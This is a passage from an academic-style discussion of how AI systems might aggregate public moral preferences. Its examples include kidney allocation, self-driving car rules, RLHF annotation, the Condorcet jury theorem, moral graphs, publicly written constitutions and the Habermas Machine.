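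Traits that the agent must not use, such as wealth, can still affect its decisions indirectly. Patients with poor access to doctors may get a diagnosis later and so join the waiting list later. An agent that rewards long waits will then favour patients who had better access, even though it has no data on their wealth. Auditors need the excluded data to find such effects. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest comparing the chances of, for example, black and white patients who are otherwise equal.

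An audit's result depends on what "otherwise equal" means. If auditors compare patients who match on every feature the agent uses, including waiting time, they will find no difference, because the agent can't tell those patients apart. If they compare patients who are equally ill, they may find a gap. So before an audit can detect a bias, someone has to decide whether waiting time is a fair reason for unequal chances or a product of unfair access.

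### Correcting choices towards an ideal

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also want to correct the choices themselves. They describe a surgeon who had to choose a recipient at 3 a.m., half asleep and with no time to read the patients' charts. They argue that an agent should predict what the surgeon would decide if informed, rational and impartial, rather than copy that judgment. Most people already accept these standards when they criticise others, so the correction is meant to apply people's own values more faithfully.

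Experiments could estimate some of these corrections. Suppose 60% of participants favour a non-drinker over a former drinker, but only 45% do so after researchers explain that both would live equally long with a new kidney. Ignorance would then account for about 15 percentage points of that preference. Researchers could measure confusion by varying how many features people have to consider at once.

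The main difficulty is checking the result. A 15-point average change doesn't show which uninformed participants would have changed their minds, and nobody can observe what a perfectly impartial version of a person would choose. The result may also depend on which information people receive. A lecture on survival rates and one on the causes of addiction might move people in different directions, even if both were accurate. People also disagree about what counts as impartial. Some think that favouring parents is a bias, while others think it is fair to the children.

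Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the agent's prediction only as evidence about what is right, and would leave the decision to the surgeon, who could reconsider if the agent disagreed. But Chan and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, found that even a made-up assessment can change people's choices about kidneys. A tired surgeon might defer to the agent, so it would be safer to record the surgeon's own judgment before showing the prediction.

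### Limits that no vote can change

Fixed limits don't require guessing what people would think under better conditions. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) issued 20 rules. The ninth forbids cars to distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents. Commission member Christoph Lütge based this rule on the inviolability of human dignity in an interview for TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. Another rule bars self-learning systems that undermine the other rules, so a car would not be allowed to act on a preference for the young learned from millions of clicks.

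The limits are compatible with some public preferences. Cars must put human life before animals and property, as visitors to the Moral Machine also wanted. Programming that generally reduces the number of injuries may be acceptable. But the commission thought that no one could write a program for a real choice between one life and another that would be beyond ethical question.

A limit that suits one decision may be wrong for another. Almost everyone in Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's surveys thought that age should affect who gets a kidney. A hospital that copied the German list would have to ignore age, even though its public considers it relevant. It would also have to decide whether the ban covered expected years of life, which depend heavily on age.

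### Who decides what counts as a bias?

The German rules came from a commission of 14 people appointed by the transport minister. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, a consumer advocate, the head of an automobile club and two executives from carmakers. For most AI systems, the developers choose the values, often without saying so.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, shows that whose biases end up in the agent depends on the annotators' role. If their role is to extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, an annotator who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake. If it is to provide evidence about some fact or about the community's views, an annotator who disagrees may have noticed something the designers missed. If annotators have the authority to decide as representatives of the public, the designers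 have no right to overrule them just because they disagree.

In 2022, OpenAI's researchers said openly that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, to their own preferences. When choosing annotators, they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off. That makes sense if annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgment, but defeats the purpose if they are meant to represent the public. Coyne warns that developers who claim public authority while filtering out disagreement can make themselves look less responsible for the results than they are.

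Coyne recommends separating the questions and giving each to people in the appropriate role. In a kidney programme, doctors could judge whether obesity makes a transplant riskier, and a representative group of the public could decide how much dependants should matter. Anti-discrimination law could settle whether race may count at all. Victor would then have to justify his penalty for obesity as a medical claim, which other doctors could check.

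## Do combined choices have moral authority, or must people's reasons be asked for too?

Suppose a representative public panel decides that dependants should count heavily in a kidney programme. Patient B, who has waited seven years and has no dependants, then loses the kidney to patient C, who has waited four years and has three dependants. The programme can tell B that this is what most people wanted. Whether B has reason to accept that answer depends on what authority the panel's combined choices have.

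### Fairness and consent

Gabriel starts from John Rawls's observation that reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about value, and that evidence and argument won't bring them all to agree. Even if a designer discovered the true moral theory, many people affected by the agent would not believe it. Building the theory into the agent anyway would impose one group's values on everyone else, which Gabriel thinks could become a form of domination if the technology is powerful. Designers should therefore look for principles that people can accept as fair despite their disagreements. Halpern and colleagues describe the task similarly.

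Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, compares this argument to the American slogan "no taxation without representation". (This is Seth Baum, not the Kevin Baum who wrote with Slavkovik.) People should have a say in decisions that affect them, and programmers have no special right to decide for everyone. This is a good reason to consult kidney patients and their families, but it gives much less authority to the answers of people who happened to visit a website or sign up for small paid tasks, who supplied most of the data on cars and kidneys.

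Voting may also add consent. Gabriel argues that a vote can show not only that a principle is justified but also that people have actively endorsed it, and that this endorsement can make it binding in a way it otherwise would not be. But someone who compares invented patients for a few dollars hasn't agreed to live under the result. To agree, they would at least have to know what the programme will do with their answers. Even then, a person on the losing side has consented at most to the procedure, not to the verdict. Democracies make losing easier to accept by protecting rights, allowing appeals and holding later elections, but a survey has none of these safeguards unless its designers add them.

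### When a majority is likely to be right

The hope that individual errors cancel out has a precise form in the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785. An odd number *n* of people vote on two options, one of which is correct. Each person has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct one, and their votes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

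Here *k* is the number of correct votes, the sum runs from the smallest majority up to *n*, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, this gives 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 64.8%. Larger groups do better, but only if *p* is above one half:

| Voters | Majority right, if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each voter is right 40% of the time |
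|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the theorem to more than two options in 2001. They showed that the correct option tends to get the most votes if each voter is more likely to choose it than any single alternative.

Moral questions make each of these conditions doubtful. If B's and C's claims are on a par, there is no correct answer for the crowd to find. If there is one, nobody can measure how often voters get it right without already knowing it. Baum points out that this undermines combining the claim that crowds reach better results with the appeal to fairness. The claim about results needs a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd, and the appeal to fairness was supposed to avoid choosing such a standard.

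Gabriel notes that people in the past accepted many practices that we now consider serious injustices. On those questions, a typical person was presumably more likely to be wrong than right, so consulting more people would have made the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer.

Voters also share a culture and, in a survey, the wording of the questions, so their errors are not independent. Suppose that each voter is right 75% of the time on seven questions out of ten, but that a common prejudice lowers this to 30% on the other three. The majority in a very large group will then get seven questions right and three wrong, and adding more people won't change that, even though the average voter's accuracy of 61.5% seems high enough for the theorem.

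*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* makes a more modest claim about accuracy, mostly on questions of fact. It adds that a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. This seems true, and it doesn't depend on the majority being right. For example, one participant might point out that extra credit for parents penalises people who can't have children. A method that records only choices would count this person as one more vote for B and lose their point.

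### Decisions that come before the vote

Baum mainly objects that society has no single aggregate view for an agent to discover. Designers have to decide whose views to include (standing), how to identify those views (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Different decisions produce different "views of society", and some results could be catastrophic.

One of Baum's examples is a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to drive. Passengers gain from a quick trip, while nearly everyone else gains from lower emissions. A study Baum cites found that energy use per mile can vary by 13% depending on how the car's software drives. The designer has given standing only to the passengers, without any fraud or prejudice.

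Other exclusions are harder to avoid. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and people who aren't born yet can't answer surveys, although they may eventually far outnumber everyone alive today. Designers also can't leave the question of whom to include to a vote, because somebody has to decide who takes part in the first round. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

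Designers who instead program an ethical theory face many of the same questions. If the agent is to maximise welfare, for example, they must decide whether the welfare of animals and future people counts. Baum accepts this, and concludes that these decisions may matter more than whether the agent follows a theory or the public. So the objection shows that designers can't stay neutral by asking people, but not that they should stop asking.

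Baum and Slavkovik worry more that these decisions will go unnoticed. A developer who trains a reward model on pooled comparisons may never notice having adopted something close to a Borda count. Even an explicit vote leaves some moral decisions to be made. In their example of the war photograph, two considerations favour leaving it up and one favours removing it, but each option also has one consideration against it. If the agent may do anything with at least two considerations in its favour, it may only leave the photograph up. If a single consideration against an option rules it out, the agent may do neither. Even if the public supplied all of the considerations, somebody would still have to choose the threshold.

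Baum and Slavkovik would keep social aggregation, but they want designers to state their assumptions and let other people challenge and revise them. This position is compatible with *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment*, although they present it as a disagreement. That paper also treats who participates and which rule to use as open questions, and it proposes ways to handle them, such as representative citizens' assemblies and dedicated representatives for small children and animals. Its strongest reply is that developers already combine conflicting feedback, often by an opaque method. Refusing to choose a voting rule would leave that method in place.

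Gabriel concedes that there is no final answer to who gets to choose the participants. In practice, a legislature or hospital board would pick the first group. That choice would be easier to defend if patients could challenge it and a later group could change it.

### Are preferences the wrong thing to combine?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to what is being combined. They distinguish what is good for a person, what that person thinks is best overall, and whether something meets a particular standard. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up these answers might reasonably measure enjoyment, but it can't settle whether the model should generate the stories, because the users weren't asked about the law or the writers.

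Much of the feedback used to train language models records annotators' judgements of whether an answer is helpful or harmless, so it is evidence about a standard rather than about the annotators' own preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with such standards. In their view, each system should follow norms that suit its social role, and the people with a stake in it should negotiate and agree on those norms. A good personal assistant, for instance, would recognise that some choices are hard and help the user think them through without pretending to know the best answer. It would also refuse to harm other people on the user's behalf.

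For kidney allocation, this would mean asking what a fair allocator does. Impartiality is presumably part of the role, so a common dislike of obese patients would not count, although a tally of choices would include it. Part of the objection doesn't apply to the kidney studies, though, because Keswani and colleagues asked people to imagine sitting on a hospital committee rather than to say what they personally wanted.

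In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that a ranking shows what somebody puts first but not why. One group may rank free speech above content moderation because it helps people find the truth, and another may rank moderation first because it protects people's dignity and safety. They could debate these reasons and perhaps change each other's minds. A table of preferences leaves the reasons out, so their disagreement looks like a difference in taste.

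Reasons also matter when circumstances change. Some of the kidney interviewees cared about waiting time because patients suffer on dialysis, and others because of fairness. If a new treatment made dialysis painless, the first group might stop caring about waiting time, while the second would have no reason to. An agent trained only on their choices would treat both groups the same.

However, people's reasons are not always reliable. Most respondents in Hauser and colleagues' study could not justify the distinction they had drawn between two runaway-train cases, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases influenced which principles philosophers endorsed. Negotiation may also fail to produce norms that the stakeholders in a kidney programme all accept. The programme must still allocate the next kidney, and waiting for agreement favours whoever benefits from the current rules.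 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a better account of what people should be asked about, but their proposal still needs a fallback for disagreement, which will be some form of aggregation.

### Extracting a principle from verdicts

Researchers can derive principles without relying on people's own explanations by looking for a rule that fits their verdicts. Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, tried this with 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, to which about 1,200 people had given some 15,500 answers. The dilemmas set one pedestrian against two, women against men, and people crossing legally against people crossing illegally. Half involved adults and half children.

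The researchers took the action the majority preferred in each dilemma and described it by how many more people of each kind it spared than the alternative. A program then searched for a rule that accepted all 16 preferred actions and rejected all 16 alternatives. It began with a rule that accepted everything and tightened it step by step until it rejected every alternative.

The majority had spared the people crossing legally every time, even when this meant saving one boy instead of two girls. The researchers summarised the policy as sparing people crossing legally over those crossing illegally. The program's actual rule also had conditions on gender and age, although legality alone would have fitted all 16 verdicts. These extra conditions could affect decisions in cases nobody judged.

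People can read a written rule, and an agent can trace a decision back to the cases behind it. But Awad and colleagues did not ask the 1,200 people whether they accepted the rule, and a person might hesitate to endorse it after seeing that it sacrifices two girls for one boy. The researchers also suggest that the rule could help decide when a car should protect its driver over pedestrians crossing illegally. The 16 dilemmas were all about pedestrians, so this extends the rule to a conflict that respondents had not considered.

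The researchers meant the study as a demonstration. In their framework, experts choose which features to include, and the public's preferences break the tie when experts can't agree. This limited authority suits the evidence, because 16 majority verdicts can help choose between policies that experts already consider defensible but are a weak basis for a general principle.

### Asking which value is wiser

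Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked people for their values directly. Their 500 participants were representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl asking what to do about a possible abortion. The process then had three steps:

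1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the answer should pay attention to. If someone began with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made themselves or about people they admired. It then wrote the result on a "values card" for the participant to correct.
2. Participants read stories about a person who moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser.
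3. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that type of situation. Together, the arrows form what they call a moral graph.

The result had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers used PageRank, a method designed to rank web pages, to find the wisest values. A value ranks highly if people judged it wiser than values that also rank highly.

Participants liked the process, which took a median of 15 minutes. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, even if others had judged another value wiser. For comparison, the researchers ran two public consultations using a method that Anthropic had tried, and the moral graph did better on questions like these.

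What the participants agreed on is less clear. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may be due to persuasive storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could influence the result. Researchers could test this by showing other participants equally persuasive stories in which the person moves in the opposite direction. If majorities approved of those too, the arrows would be weak evidence of which values participants consider wiser.

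The subject also made agreement easier. One value for the abortion question was to encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and another was to help her find people with more life experience. A chatbot can do both, and people who disagree about whether abortion is wrong can approve of both. Their agreement on how to talk to the girl is worth knowing about, but it isn't agreement on the moral question.

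Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't want to aggregate values by averaging them or picking the most popular. Yet they used majority votes to draw the arrows and PageRank to rank the values, and the choice of method affected the outcome. "Informed Autonomy", the value most often expressed by participants who had had or considered an abortion, rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part. It slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes instead. They take this as a sign that PageRank brings out expertise, but the result covers one value on one topic, and their interpretation assumes that these participants' view was the wiser one.

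The researchers left out conflicts they could not resolve, which they say arose about 4% of the time, and ignored the arrows in one small cycle. For questions where one side must lose, they expect more cycles and suggest voting or separate models for different people. Kidney allocation is such a question, and separate models can't help with it. The researchers had not trained a model on the graph when they published, so the study shows how people felt about the process, but not how an agent guided by it would behave.

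### Constitutions with public input

Developers can also train a language model on a constitution, a written list of principles that the model uses to judge possible answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project let the public write one. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 statements on a website and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. The organisers kept statements with broad support across the opinion groups they found, merged similar ones and rewrote them as principles.

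About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched those in the constitution written by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic trained a small model on each version. People found the two models equally helpful and harmless, and the model trained on the public version showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. The following year, Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

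Keeping only statements with broad support drops the most divisive questions without resolving them. It can also favour statements that are too vague to oppose. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of a principle that the model should choose the answer with "the most good qualities". Nobody would vote against that, but it doesn't help a model decide between honesty and kindness. They also object that several principles may apply to the same answer, with nothing to show which takes priority.

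In OpenAI's collective alignment project, published in August 2025, more than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to contested requests and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the document, and OpenAI changed it in several places where they did not. The company rejected a change that would have let its models produce more political content tailored to particular people, because of the risk of large-scale political targeting.

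That may have been a wise decision, but it shows that the participants only had the authority to advise, while the company decided which advice to take. Anthropic likewise chose which of the public's principles to adopt. In both projects, the public's input could improve the document, but nobody outside the company had the right to insist on a change. A developer in this position can fairly say that it consulted people, but not that the public chose its model's values.

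### Statements a group can accept

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an AI system, to help people reach agreement through discussion. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair discussion can lead people to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

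Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on political questions such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's common ground, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule then picked the winner from these predictions. Members criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

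Participants preferred the system's statements to ones written by human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to converge during the discussion. The successful statements gave some space to the minority's criticisms. The main findings held up in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

This preserves much more of what people think than counting clicks does, and it lets them object before the result is final. But like the food-rescue system, it relies on predicted votes and a voting rule, so it doesn't avoid the problems of aggregation. A group can also approve of a statement because it is balanced. For example, "We should consider lowering the voting age, provided that schools teach more about politics" might satisfy everyone but leave a government unsure what to do. The experiment did not test whether the statements were specific enough to guide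 an agent, because no agent had to act on them.

### Does agreement on principles survive the next case?

Gabriel discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found broad agreement on five principles, including transparency, privacy, and justice and fairness. The documents differed substantially on what these principles mean and how to apply them. Fairness, for example, might require only that a system treat people without bias, or it might also concern who ends up better off. Agreeing that a system should be fair therefore does little to settle a patient's case when the decision depends on which meaning is used.

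Even clear principles can leave the original conflict unresolved. Suppose Iris, Omar and Dana, who judged patients by years of life gained, waiting time and dependants respectively, compromise on a constitution that tells the agent to consider all three. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* suggests treating principles like these as voters that rank the options. Each principle would rank patients A, B and C as the user who favours it did, so the agent would face the same cycle as before, even though all three users support the constitution.

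The users could add weights or priorities, but then they would have to argue about those rules instead of individual decisions. Iris, for example, would want years of life to come first. That is still an improvement, because they would be arguing before they knew which patients would be on the list. This resembles Rawls's idea, which Gabriel also considers for AI, of choosing principles without knowing one's own place in society.

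Asking for reasons sometimes removes a disagreement. If Omar cares about waiting time only because he takes it as a sign of urgency, and doctors can measure urgency directly, he may agree to use that measure instead. If he thinks that letting anyone jump the queue is unfair, asking him will only make his disagreement with Iris clearer. A designer can't tell from Omar's choices which view he holds, which is a good reason to ask him.

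Researchers could test whether a principle has settled a disagreement by having people apply it separately to new cases and checking whether their verdicts agree more often than before. The moral graph study tested instead whether values carried over from one question to another. Participants were about equally likely to judge a value wise for their chosen question whether it came from that question (38.2%) or another (38.3%). Klingefjord and colleagues see this as evidence that the values apply widely. The result doesn't show that two people who share a value would give the same advice, and values that fit every question equally well may be too general to decide any of them.

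Some conflicts will remain after people have given their reasons, and the programme will need a voting rule, a lottery or a committee to settle them. But if the reasons were recorded, patient B could respond to them and not just to a vote count. If the rule favours parents because other people depend on their care, B might reply that he looks after a disabled neighbour, so the same reason should apply to him.
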